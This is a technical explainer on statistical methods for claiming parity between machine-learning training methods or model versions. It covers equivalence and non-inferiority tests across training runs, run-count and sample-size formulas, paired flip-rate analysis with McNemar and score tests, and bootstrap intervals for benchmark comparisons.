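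Comparing the methods on a shared benchmark supports a narrower claim, because it only shows how they perform on those questions, and one method may happen to suit them. Extra training runs cannot reveal this, because the resulting models are all tested on the same questions. Resampling the questions, which the next section covers, extends the claim to similar questions, but only other benchmarks can show whether it holds for a different kind of task.

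### Testing equivalence across runs

The two one-sided tests work as before, except that each run now counts as one observation, however many questions it answered. Let n_T and n_C be the number of runs of the test and reference methods, and s_T and s_C the standard deviations of their scores. Write A = s_T² / n_T and B = s_C² / n_C. The standard error is then √(A + B), and the critical value c comes from the t distribution with

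ν = (A + B)² / (A² / (n_T − 1) + B² / (n_C − 1))

degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a larger critical value. This is the Welch version of the test, which allows the two methods to vary by different amounts.

Scores from two training methods often vary by different amounts from run to run. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how models learn to use tools, ran the same reinforcement learning three times from each of two starting points. The average scores were 69.58% and 67.47%, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. A test that assumes equal variances has 4 degrees of freedom and gives a 90% interval of about 0.8 to 3.5 points for the difference. Welch's test, which does not assume equal variances, has only 2.1 degrees of freedom because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three runs with the larger standard deviation. Its interval is about 0.3 to 3.9 points.

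Each run should repeat every random step in the method and reapply the rule for choosing which saved version of the model to evaluate. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated only the last stage of training, starting each run from the same model, and notes that the resulting spread does not measure variation in the whole pipeline. If both methods start from the same released model, repeating only the later training is reasonable, but the claim then applies only to that starting model.

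### The power and run-count formulas

Before training anything, a developer can estimate the chance that the study will succeed. As before, m is the margin and d the true difference, now between the methods' averages. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Knopov and Shvai give the approximate power of the equivalence test as

power = Φ((m − d) / SE − z) + Φ((m + d) / SE − z) − 1,

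where z is 1.645 for α = 5% in each test. If the result is negative, the power is approximately zero. For d = 0, solving for n gives

n ≥ 2τ² (z + z′)² / m²,

where z′ depends on the target power. For 80% power, each end of the interval may cross the margin in 10% of studies, so z′ is 1.282. Putting in the numbers gives

n ≥ 17.1 × (τ / m)².

Halving the margin or doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the number of runs. For a non-inferiority test, which only checks that the cheaper method is not worse by more than the margin, the factor of 17.1 becomes 12.4. With α = 2.5%, the factor is 21.0 for equivalence and 15.7 for non-inferiority.

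These normal-based formulas give slightly too few runs in small studies, so Knopov and Shvai replace the normal distribution with the t distribution, which usually adds one or two runs. The run counts below use the t distribution. In their simulations, the predicted power was within 2.5 percentage points of the actual power when there were at least five runs per method and the predicted power was at least 20%. The prediction was unreliable with two or three runs, so they advise using at least five even when the formula gives fewer.

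The two methods do not need the same number of runs. If a run of the test method costs a tenth as much, 8 reference runs and 25 test runs give about the same standard error as 12 of each, at about 20% lower cost. However, the smaller reference group leaves fewer degrees of freedom, which slightly reduces statistical power.

### A comparison that two runs could not settle

In the experiment mentioned at the start, Knopov trained joint energy-based models, which are image classifiers that also learn which images are typical. Averaged over five test sets, the reference method's AUROC was 0.6998 and 0.7047 in its two runs, and the test method's was 0.7003 and 0.7155. The test method's mean was 0.0056 higher, and the margin was 0.01.

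The standard error is 0.0080, and having only 1.2 degrees of freedom raises the critical value from 1.645 to about 4.7. The 90% interval runs from −0.032 to +0.043, almost four times as wide as the range from −0.01 to +0.01. That is why the equivalence test gave p = 0.33.

Knopov and Shvai then simulated the same design with the spread seen in those four runs. Even if the two methods were equal, only about 3% of such studies would have shown equivalence, and those would be the ones whose results happened to be unusually close together. The table shows how many runs would be enough at different margins if the methods are equal.

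| Margin (AUROC) | Runs per method for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45 | 56 |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.015 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 5 (formula gives 4) | 5 |

Parity is easiest to show when the two methods perform exactly equally. If the true difference is the observed 0.0056, twelve runs per method give only 36% power, and reaching 80% takes about 42 runs per method. A developer who expects the cheaper method to perform slightly worse should include that difference in the power formula.

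The figure of 12 is very rough because it depends on a standard deviation estimated from two runs per method. Under the usual normal assumptions, the data are compatible with needing anywhere from 4 to about 430 runs.

### Checks on real training runs

Knopov and Shvai tested the formula outside simulations on two public collections of trained models. One contains 1,000 small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images and were trained identically except for the seed. The other, the MultiBERTs, contains 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT, with results on several tasks. The table covers three of these tasks: sentiment classification (SST-2) and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE).

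| Collection | Test items | Average accuracy | SD between runs (points) | Runs per method for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 networks | 10,000 | 48.7% | 1.4 | 33 |
| MultiBERTs, MNLI | 9,815 | 84.3% | 0.2 | 5 (formula gives 3) |
| MultiBERTs, SST-2 | 872 | 92.0% | 0.5 | 5 |
| MultiBERTs, RTE | 277 | 62.8% | 6.1 | 636 |

The number of runs needed depends on the benchmark, so a developer cannot take it from a different one. For the same kind of model trained in the same way, one task needs 5 runs and another needs 636. On RTE, even a 5-point margin requires 27 runs per method.

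Knopov and Shvai checked the power directly by drawing two groups at random from 1,000 networks and testing them for equivalence, 5,000 times for each group size. Both groups came from the same method, so the true difference was zero. At a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gives 12 runs and predicts a power of 83%, while the actual power was 79%. When they shifted one group's scores by exactly the margin, the test wrongly showed equivalence at most 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

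They also compared two methods that really differ, the optimizers Adam and SGD. Across ten pairs of networks, the two were equivalent within 1 point, with a 90% interval of −0.80 to +0.77 for the difference. Only 4% of the possible choices of two pairs from those ten pass the same test, and only 7% of the choices of five.

Changing the learning rate of the MultiBERTs had very different effects on the three tasks. On MNLI, the two learning rates gave equivalent results within a margin of 1 point. On SST-2, the difference was 0.84 points, but its interval of 0.67 to 1.01 extended just past that margin, so the equivalence test failed. On RTE, the results differed by almost 10 points.

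### Whether to match runs by seed

The optimizer comparison paired networks that had the same seed. Subtracting within pairs removes some of the variation caused by the seed if a seed that is good for one method is also good for the other. The developer can then apply the equivalence test to the differences, with n − 1 degrees of freedom for n pairs.

Pairing runs by seed sometimes makes a comparison much less noisy. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two reinforcement-learning methods on math problems, using the same three seeds for both. For the smaller of its two models, each method's scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, but the differences within pairs were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.2.

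In other experiments, pairing runs by seed does not help. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) also compared two reinforcement-learning methods with three shared seeds. The differences in first-attempt accuracy were −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points, which vary more than either method's own scores. In the CIFAR-10 optimizer comparison, networks with the same seed tended to deviate from their methods' averages in opposite directions, and Knopov and Shvai calculate that a new study would need 18 matched pairs, compared with 14 unmatched runs per method. A developer should decide before training whether to pair the runs, and should not switch later to whichever analysis gives the narrower interval.

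### Using a pilot study to set the number of runs

A developer who does not know the standard deviation can estimate it from a few pilot runs and put the estimate into the formula. Knopov and Shvai suggest four to six pilot runs per method. The simplest approach is to leave the pilot runs out of the final test, because otherwise the size of the study would depend on data that the test also analyzes.

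A test on the 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks used pilots of five runs per method to set the size of the final studies, with a target power of 80%. The final studies showed equivalence only 66% of the time at a margin of 1.73 points and 60% of the time at a margin of 1 point. About two-thirds of the pilots led to a final study that was too small.

The shortfall has two causes. First, a variance estimated from a few runs is more often too low than too high, which would cause a shortfall even if scores were normally distributed. Second, a minority of the CIFAR-10 runs score badly, as much as 8 points below the typical score, and a pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing none of the worst 5%.

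A developer can fix this by replacing the pilot's variance with a cautious estimate, its upper 80% confidence bound. With five pilot runs of each method, the bound is about 1.74 times the pooled variance, which raises the required number of runs by nearly the same factor. This adjustment raised the success rate to 80% at the wider margin and 78% at the narrower one. At the wider margin, the average total including the pilot was 50 runs, compared with 34 for the simple pilot and 24 for a developer who already knew the standard deviation. At the narrower margin, the corresponding totals were 121, 77 and 66.

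No such correction protects against rare failures that never appear in the data. Suppose the test method matches the reference in nine runs out of ten but scores 20 points lower in the tenth. It scores 2 points lower on average, yet 59% of studies with five runs of the test method would include no failed run and so would miss the gap. Developers should therefore report every run's score and treat the failure rate as a separate result. The Greek-language experiment, where one of three runs scored almost 8 points below the others, may be such a failure.

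### How much language models vary between runs

Several papers from 2026 retrained language models with different seeds. Most used only two or three runs, but together they give a rough idea of how much results vary between seeds.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on grade-school math problems. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, direct preference optimization (DPO) had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three runs, while the related methods KTO and SimPO had 1.8. With 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%. The paper gives their standard deviation as 2.01, but the usual formula, which divides by n − 1, gives 2.8. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points for DPO and a variant of it.

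For reinforcement learning, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and found less variation in the larger ones. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained a model three times to carry out software tasks. Its figures combine several sources of variation, because one run used a different learning rate and the scoring is noisy. When the researchers evaluated one of the models twice, its score changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks. Repeating the evaluation reduces that noise with far less compute than retraining, but it does not reduce the variation between runs.

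The last column of the table applies the run-count formula to an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, 80% power and α = 5%.

| Training | Source | SD between runs (points) | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.5B parameters | Li | 0.6 | 5 |
| KTO and SimPO, 1.5B | Li | 1.8 | 15 |
| DPO, 3B | Li | 2.8 | 36 |
| DPO and a variant | *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | 0.3–0.5 | 5 |
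| Reinforcement learning, math, 1.5B and 7B | *The Illusion of Diversity* | 0.4–0.6 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, code, 7B | *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 0.7–1.0 | 5–6 |
| Reinforcement learning, code, 32B | *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 0.2–0.5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, software tasks, 8B | *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 0.8–1.0 | 5–6 |
| Supervised training, Greek reasoning | Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 4.4 | 84 |

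These counts are only a starting point for planning. When a standard deviation is estimated from three runs, its 95% interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it. Some projects also see much more variation. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few processors, assumes a standard deviation of about 5 points. That would raise the last column to 108 runs per method, although the 5-point figure comes from one author's experiments.

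Scores on one kind of question can vary more between training runs than the overall score does. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall but differed by 2 points on questions with four events. Two KTO runs differed by 2.5 points overall and 6.5 on those questions. A developer who wants to claim parity on a particular kind of question needs to calculate how many runs that specific claim requires.

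Checking that the runs really differ should come before calculating any spread. Li found that three DPO runs with different seeds had all scored exactly 51.18% because the training code had not passed the seed to the component that orders the data. After the fix, three new runs averaged 49.08%. When runs are identical, their standard deviation is zero, and a careless equivalence test would pass at any margin larger than the observed difference. Li's larger comparison of 20 DPO variants is still hard to interpret for this reason. For 12 of them, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, yet the results table gives every variant a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points in accuracy.

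### When a model can be trained only once

Large training runs can cost too much to repeat. One run of each method still supports a claim about the two resulting models, which is often what their users need. But it can't show how much results vary between training runs, even with more test questions or repeated scoring. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained its models only once, citing the cost, and evaluated them with three seeds, so the small spread it reports reflects only variation in scoring.

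A developer can use a standard deviation from repeated runs elsewhere, if there is reason to think the variation is similar. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) ran a large training recipe three times, estimated the success rate each run was approaching, and found a variation of about ±0.02. It then used this as the error margin when comparing single runs of modified recipes. That is a sensible guard against overinterpreting small gains, but a difference below 0.02 does not establish parity, because the study could not detect differences that small. Showing parity within 0.02 would require much less variation than that.

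A standard deviation borrowed from earlier runs is also uncertain. Suppose three earlier runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the developer now trains each method once. If 0.5 were known to be exact, the 95% interval for the difference would extend 1.4 points to either side. Because it is estimated from three runs, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 4.30 and the interval extends 3.0 points. The developer then can't show parity within a 2-point margin unless the test method scores at least a point higher than the reference.

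When repeating full-scale runs is too expensive, the alternative is to run both methods at a smaller scale, enough times for a proper test, and to train once at full scale as a check. This supports a claim about the methods at the smaller scale, but the result may not hold at full scale. In Li's experiments with 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO was the worst of the five methods that don't use reinforcement learning, but at 7 billion it was the best of them.

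Whichever approach they take, developers should state which sources of variation their intervals include. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested 104 combinations of models and training datasets once each, states that its intervals cover variation in the evaluation data but not the full variation between training runs. A developer with eight runs per method at 7 billion parameters and one per method at 70 billion could write that the methods were equivalent within 2 points at 7 billion, and that the two 70-billion-parameter models were also equivalent within 2 points on the same benchmark.

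## Comparing models on the same test questions: paired differences and bootstrap intervals

When two models answer the same test questions, the uncertainty in their score difference comes from the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The share of such questions is the flip rate. The flip rate and the number of questions determine how small a margin a benchmark can support. Most of the worked examples so far assumed a flip rate of 10%.

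### The two-by-two table

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with versions modified to run more cheaply. One modified version of Llama-3.1 8B used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers in its attention computation. The original and modified models answered the same 25,282 questions from six benchmarks.

| | 8-bit version right | 8-bit version wrong |
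|---|---|---|
| Original right | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| Original wrong | 1,042 | 13,512 |

Here the original plays the part of the reference model and the 8-bit version that of the test model. Call the 1,241 questions that only the reference model gets right losses (L), and the 1,042 that only the test model gets right gains (G). With N questions, the observed difference D and the flip rate F are

D = (G − L) / N = −0.79 points,

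F = (G + L) / N = 9.0%.

To get the standard error, score each question +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 if the models agree. The average of these values is D. The average of their squares is F, because both kinds of flip square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, so

SE = √((F − D²) / N).

D² is usually negligible, so the standard error is approximately √(F / N). In the example, it is 0.19 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to −0.4.

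Many comparisons treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. The variance per question is then p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), where p and q are the two accuracies. For the same data, this gives a standard error of 0.44 points and an interval from −1.6 to +0.1. The standard error is too large because the formula includes shared variation that cancels when both models answer the same questions. If both models score 50% and 10% of questions flip, the variance per question is 0.5 by the unpaired formula and 0.1 by the paired one, so the unpaired standard error is √5, or about 2.2, times too large. With a 1.5-point margin, the paired analysis of the 8-bit model shows non-inferiority, but the unpaired analysis does not.

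The advantage of pairing is smaller for models that have less in common. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons among five open models from different developers and product lines. The unpaired analysis typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, so it overstated the standard error by a factor of about 1.5. Two models trained from the same starting model probably fall between these cases.

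Readers cannot work out the flip rate from two published scores. Scores of 71% and 70% are compatible with any flip rate from 1% to 59%, and on 1,000 questions the standard error of the difference could be from 0.3 to 2.4 points. A developer who claims parity should therefore publish the table or, better, every model's result on every question. Checking that the models answered the same questions is also worthwhile. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* found public leaderboard entries where the original and the compressed model had no questions in common, although the leaderboard showed their scores side by side.

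### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for such a table is McNemar's test, published in 1947. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version that tests only for a loss in accuracy. If the two models are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the p-value for L losses and G gains is the probability of at least L heads in L + G fair coin tosses. For 1,241 losses among 2,283 flips, it is about 0.00002.

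The table shows six of their results, with 95% intervals calculated from their counts. The last column adds the outcome of a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin.

| Modified version | Flip rate | One-sided p | 95% interval (points) | Verdict at 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unchanged and run again | 1.3% | 0.63 | −0.12 to +0.16 | Non-inferior |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 8.7% | 0.60 | −0.32 to +0.41 | Non-inferior |
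| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention | 9.0% | 0.00002 | −1.16 to −0.42 | Inconclusive |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | Below 0.00001 | −2.17 to −1.29 | Inferior |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention | 4.2% | 0.025 | −0.57 to just below 0 | Worse but non-inferior |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8-dynamic) | 3.2% | 0.063 | −0.44 to +0.05 | Non-inferior |

The test detected a loss of only 0.3 points in the larger model. The test did not flag the unchanged model, which gave different results on 1.3% of questions in its second run because of rounding errors. Running the model on different hardware or software changed the results on up to 2.8% of questions.

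A model can have a high flip rate without having become worse. The FP8 version of Llama 8B flips on 8.7% of questions, with slightly more gains than losses, though some earlier work treated a flip rate of 5% as a sign of degradation. Models with equal scores can also behave differently. In the most extreme case in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a compressed model and its original had the same score on 198 questions, but each was right on 34 questions that the other got wrong. The 95% interval for the difference in their scores extends about 8 points to either side of zero.

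A non-significant result from McNemar's test does not rule out a loss. The pooled test clearly detects a loss for the 4-bit version of Llama 8B. On the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard alone, however, the model had 395 losses and 370 gains, so p is about 0.19 and the interval runs from −1.4 to +0.5 points. A developer who reported only this benchmark could write "no significant degradation" even though the interval includes losses of more than a point.

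A difference can also be statistically significant yet small enough to support a parity claim. Kotawala gives an example from the HellaSwag benchmark, where two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so whether the difference is significant at the 5% level depends on the version. This hardly matters for a parity claim with a 1-point margin, because the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0 to 0.9 points.

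### A non-inferiority test from the same table

With the paired standard error, the non-inferiority test succeeds at the 2.5% level if

(D + m) / √((F − D²) / N) > 1.96.

McNemar's p-value depends only on the flips, so it stays the same if the developer adds more questions that both models answer correctly. The non-inferiority test also depends on the total number of questions, N, because the margin is a share of all questions. For example, 17 losses and 4 gains are a net loss of 6.5 percentage points on 200 questions but only 0.065 points on 20,000.

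Kübler and colleagues suggest skipping questions on which a model's result never changes. They had a model answer the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark ten times with some randomness, and found 5,604 such questions. Leaving these out cuts the computation by almost half and keeps most of the flips. But in a non-inferiority test, a 2-point margin on the full benchmark corresponds to almost 4 points on the shortened one. The dropped questions also contained 11% to 14% of the flips in their two trials, and those could include losses. The shortcut is therefore safer for finding faults during development than for supporting a published claim of parity.

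### When there are few flips

The normal formula fails when the two models rarely disagree. Suppose they agree on 98 of 100 questions and the test model loses the other two. The formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a lower limit of −4.7 points, so the test model passes if the margin is 5 points. But if the true loss were 5 points and there were no gains, the test model would still lose two or fewer questions, and so wrongly pass, about 12% of the time. That error rate should be 2.5%.

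Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, offers a solution known as a score test. It calculates the standard error as if the true loss were exactly m, which requires a flip rate of at least m however few flips the data contain. The steps are:

1. Compute B = −(G + L) − (2N − G + L)m and K = L × m(1 + m).
2. Compute q = (√(B² − 8NK) − B) / (4N). This is the most likely rate of losses if the true difference is −m.
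3. Compute Z = (G − L + Nm) / √(N(2q − m(1 + m))), and conclude non-inferiority if Z exceeds 1.96.

In the example, B is −12.1, K is 0.105 and q is 0.05, so Z is 1.38 and the test fails. The lower end of the matching interval is the value of −m at which Z equals 1.96, which is −7.0 points here, compared with −4.7 from the normal formula.

Tango simulated true losses of 10 points with samples of 30 to 80 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the normal-type tests wrongly found non-inferiority in up to 18.7% of samples, compared with at most 5.3% for the score test. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) reports that an equivalent test by Jun-mo Nam, accompanied by Tango's interval, has become a standard for paired medical studies.

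When no question flips, the normal formula gives an interval of zero width, but the score interval extends 3.84 / (N + 3.84) to either side of zero. Two models that agree on all 198 questions of a benchmark could therefore still differ by up to 1.9 points. With more flips, the two methods give similar limits. For 55 losses and 45 gains on 1,000 questions, both lower limits are about −3.0 points. The score interval takes no noticeable time to compute, so there is little reason not to use it for every comparison of right and wrong answers.

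These methods need a result from both models on every question. If a model runs out of time or produces no readable answer, dropping those questions can hide a real decline in performance, because failures are more likely on hard questions. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a method that keeps the incomplete pairs, but it assumes the failures are unrelated to whether the answer would have been right. For most uses, a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one, so the developer should count it as wrong.

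### How many questions a benchmark needs

If the two models are truly equal, a non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level has 80% power when

N = 7.85 × F / m².

The factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 0.84 is the normal value for 80% power. With a flip rate of 10%, a 1-point margin needs about 7,850 questions and a 2-point margin about 1,960. At that flip rate, the smallest margin that 198 questions can support is about 6.3 points. For an equivalence test, the factor is 10.5. At the 5% level, the factors are 6.2 for non-inferiority and 8.6 for equivalence.

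If the developer expects a small loss, the formula has to use the margin minus that loss. With a 1-point margin and a true loss of half a point, the number of questions needed quadruples to about 31,400.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* collected flip rates from 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The table shows the non-inferiority formula applied to the median rate for six benchmarks.

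| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Questions for a 2-point margin | Questions for a 1-point margin | Questions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (198 in the Diamond version) | 4.8% | 950 | 3,800 | 198 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 1,000 | 4,050 | 541 |
| MuSR | 3.4% | 650 | 2,650 | 756 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4.4% | 850 | 3,450 | 5,761 |
| HellaSwag | 4.5% | 900 | 3,550 | 10,042 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3% | 1,050 | 4,200 | 12,032 |

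A harder benchmark can need fewer questions than an easier one. The models in the collection scored lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on MMLU. But MMLU had a median flip rate of 14%, so it needs almost three times as many questions as GPQA for the same margin.

The paper's published question counts for equivalence tests are too small because its formula uses 0.84 where an equivalence test needs 1.28, the value in the run-count formula. They give a power of about 60%, and would have to be about 1.4 times as large to reach the intended 80%.

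Flip rates from compression are probably too low for planning a comparison of training methods, because a compressed model is a slightly altered copy of the original, while two training methods can change a model in different ways. Even two methods of compressing the same model can differ a lot. In one case from the paper, the two versions scored within 0.6 points on math questions, but an average of 17.7% of the questions flipped. A developer can get a better figure from a pilot comparison, or from two runs of the reference method if no model from the test method exists yet.

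Standard sample-size calculators can also lead to an underestimate of the number of questions needed. Kotawala considers models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results on the same question. Detecting the difference takes 1,028 questions. Several common tools give a count for unpaired data, and multiplying that count by one minus the correlation to correct for pairing gives 515, half the number needed. Calculating the sample size from the flip rate avoids this error.

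### Three inconclusive comparisons on GPQA Diamond

The three inconclusive comparisons in *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, show how little one can conclude from the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They used the Brier score instead of accuracy, with a margin of 0.015. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

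To have 80% power for equivalence at the 5% level, the audit would have needed per-question differences with a standard deviation of at most about 0.07. If one method gives a wrong answer 60% confidence and the other gives it 80%, the squared gap changes by 0.28. Changes of that size on one question in 15, in either direction, would bring the standard deviation to about 0.07 even if the methods matched on every other question.

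The audit did show equivalence in another experiment, which tested whether a model's measured confidence changes when software reports only the probabilities of its most likely next words. The average gap between confidence and accuracy changed by at most 0.00006, far inside the margin of 0.02. A benchmark can therefore support a narrow margin if the two methods give nearly the same result on every question.

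### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. It is useful when no simple formula exists, for example for an average over several benchmarks with different kinds of scores. For two fixed models it works as follows:

1. List the questions, each with both models' scores.
2. Draw N questions at random from the list with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep the two scores for each question together.
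3. Compute the difference between the models' average scores on the drawn questions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.
6. Compare the interval with the margin. For a test at the 5% level, use the 5th and 95th percentiles instead.

Drawing questions separately for each model in step 2 would break the pairs and bring back the overstated error from the unpaired formula.

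In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, the paired bootstrap wrongly found a difference between equal models between 4% and 6% of the time, against an intended 5%. Like the normal formula, it fails on small benchmarks with few flips. In the example with two losses and no gains on 100 questions, the lower end of the bootstrap interval is −5 points, compared with −7 for the score interval. If the data contain no flips, every resample gives a difference of zero.

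### Related questions

Both the formulas and the simple bootstrap assume that questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same text or many versions of one template. A model that misreads a text may get every question about it wrong.

The bootstrap can allow for this if step 2 draws whole groups instead of single questions. For planning, the number of questions has to increase by a factor called the design effect:

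1 + (k − 1)r,

where k is the average number of questions in a group and r is the correlation between the score differences within a group. Suppose 1,000 questions come from 200 texts, five for each, and r is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the 1,000 questions are worth only about 556 independent ones.

Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Kotawala examined the ten best models on MMLU-Pro and treated its 14 subjects as groups, with an average of 859 questions each. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, r was only 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5. Accounting for the grouping raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap between these two models from 432 to about 13,600, which is more than the benchmark has. Among the nine pairs of neighboring models, the benchmark was too small to detect the gap in four pairs before this adjustment and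 in six after it.

Whether subjects should count as groups depends on the claim. If a developer claims parity on these 14 subjects, the choice of subjects adds no uncertainty, and resampling questions within each subject is enough. If the claim is about academic questions in general, the 14 subjects are a small sample, and adding more questions from the same subjects would help little. In both cases, questions about the same text should count as a group. Kotawala found that with other ways of grouping the questions, the benchmark was too small for anywhere from five to all nine of the pairs. Because the grouping can affect the conclusion this much, the developer should choose the groups before seeing the results.

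### Repeated answers are not new questions

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so developers may collect several answers to each question and average their scores. This reduces the random variation from individual answers, but not from the choice of questions in the benchmark.

cstorm125 (2026), in *Benchmaxxing Series*, a blog on misleading evaluation practices, simulates a model that answers 4,000 questions eight times each. The blog computes a 95% interval for the model's accuracy in three ways.

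| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Average the eight answers to each question, then resample questions | ±1.58 points |
| Keep the questions fixed and resample the eight answers to each | ±0.81 points |
| As in the second row, then divide the standard error by √30 because there were 30 resamples | ±0.12 points |

The second interval describes only how much the score would change if the model answered the same questions again. The third has no valid interpretation, because a computer can draw any number of resamples without adding data. cstorm125 compared two identical models by the third method and found a significant difference about 40% of the time.

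An interval that is too narrow leads to false claims of parity. In the same simulation, a test model whose true loss equals the margin would pass at least 20% of the time with the third method, instead of the intended 2.5%.

When a developer collects several answers to each question, the safe procedure is to average the answers to each question and then resample the questions, counting each one once. Suppose that a benchmark has 198 questions with eight answers each, that the flip rate is 10%, and that half of the variance in the per-question differences comes from luck in the answers and half from lasting differences between the models. Averaging eight answers divides only the first half by eight, so the supportable margin falls from 6.3 points with one answer per question to 4.7 with eight. The repeated answers help, but much less than new questions would. Treating all 1,584 answers as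 separate questions would wrongly suggest that the benchmark can support a margin of 2.2 points.

### Resampling runs as well

For a claim about two training methods, the bootstrap also has to reflect the luck in training. Knopov and Shvai describe a version that resamples both runs and questions. Each round goes as follows:

1. From the test method's runs, draw as many runs as there are, with replacement. Do the same for the reference method.
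2. Draw one set of questions, or groups of related questions, with replacement. Use this same set for every run of both methods.
3. Average the scores for each method and subtract.

If the developer planned the runs as pairs with matching seeds, step 1 should draw pairs. When human raters judge the answers, they are another source of luck, which a later section covers.

Knopov and Shvai tested the procedure on simulated methods that were truly equal, with all runs sharing the same test items. They counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference of zero. When the runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in AUROC, the results were:

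| What the bootstrap resamples | Runs per method | Intervals containing the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test items only | 2 to 12 | About 53% |
| Runs and test items | 2 | 84% |
| Runs and test items | 5 to 8 | 94–95% |

Resampling only the test items is valid only for a claim about the particular trained models. Adding more training runs does not fix this. The estimate gets closer to the truth, but the interval also gets narrower because the calculation still ignores the variation between runs.

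With two runs per method, even the full procedure gives intervals that are too narrow. Resampling n runs gives, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true variance of their mean, which is half for two runs. If the test set is large enough that the choice of questions adds negligible noise, the interval extends from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of one method and a run of the other. When the methods are equally good, that interval includes zero only two times in three.

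The bootstrap intervals can also be too wide. When the runs differed little and most of the noise came from the items, 98% to 100% of the intervals contained the true difference. With intervals this wide, a developer may miss a true case of parity but will rarely claim a false one. Because of these errors, Knopov and Shvai use the bootstrap to report uncertainty and base the verdict on the t-based test that treats each run as one observation. Other developers should do the same, especially with fewer than five runs.

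### Claims about several benchmarks

Papers often compare models on several benchmarks and report the average, which can hide a loss on one benchmark, especially if small gains on the others offset it. Pooling all the questions can hide even more, because large benchmarks then dominate. In the suite that Kübler and colleagues used, MMLU-Pro supplies 48% of the questions and IFEval 2%.

Kübler and colleagues report a possible example of a real loss on one benchmark that the overall figure doesn't show. Over all six benchmarks, a version of Llama 8B with 8-bit weights had 577 losses and 549 gains (p = 0.21, 95% interval −0.4 to +0.2 points). On GPQA alone it had 17 losses and 4 gains. To check whether this could be luck, they simulated how large the most extreme result among six benchmarks would be if the models were equally accurate on all of them. They obtained p = 0.014, which suggests that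 the loss on GPQA is real.

The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because the 1,192 GPQA questions in the suite combine three versions of the benchmark, with 546, 448 and 198 questions. The smaller versions are subsets of the larger ones, so many questions count two or three times. If repeated questions always flip together, the standard error is about 1.5 times as large as the usual formula gives, and the interval for the loss on GPQA includes zero.

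To claim parity on each of several benchmarks, a developer must show it on every one. Because all the tests must pass, the developer needs no correction for multiple testing, as with TOST. *NOLLI* applied a correction when it tested 12 models for equal performance in English and Korean. It did not need one to claim that all 12 passed, but it would have needed one to claim parity for whichever models passed.

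Requiring a pass on every benchmark reduces power. If five independent benchmarks each have 80% power, the chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For an 80% chance of passing all five, each benchmark needs about 96% power, which takes about 1.7 times as many questions. With a flip rate of 10% and a 2-point margin, that is about 3,370 questions per benchmark instead of 1,960. When the claim is about training methods, an unlucky run can lower the scores on all five benchmarks, so the results are not fully independent and the chance of passing all five is usually somewhat higher than 33%.

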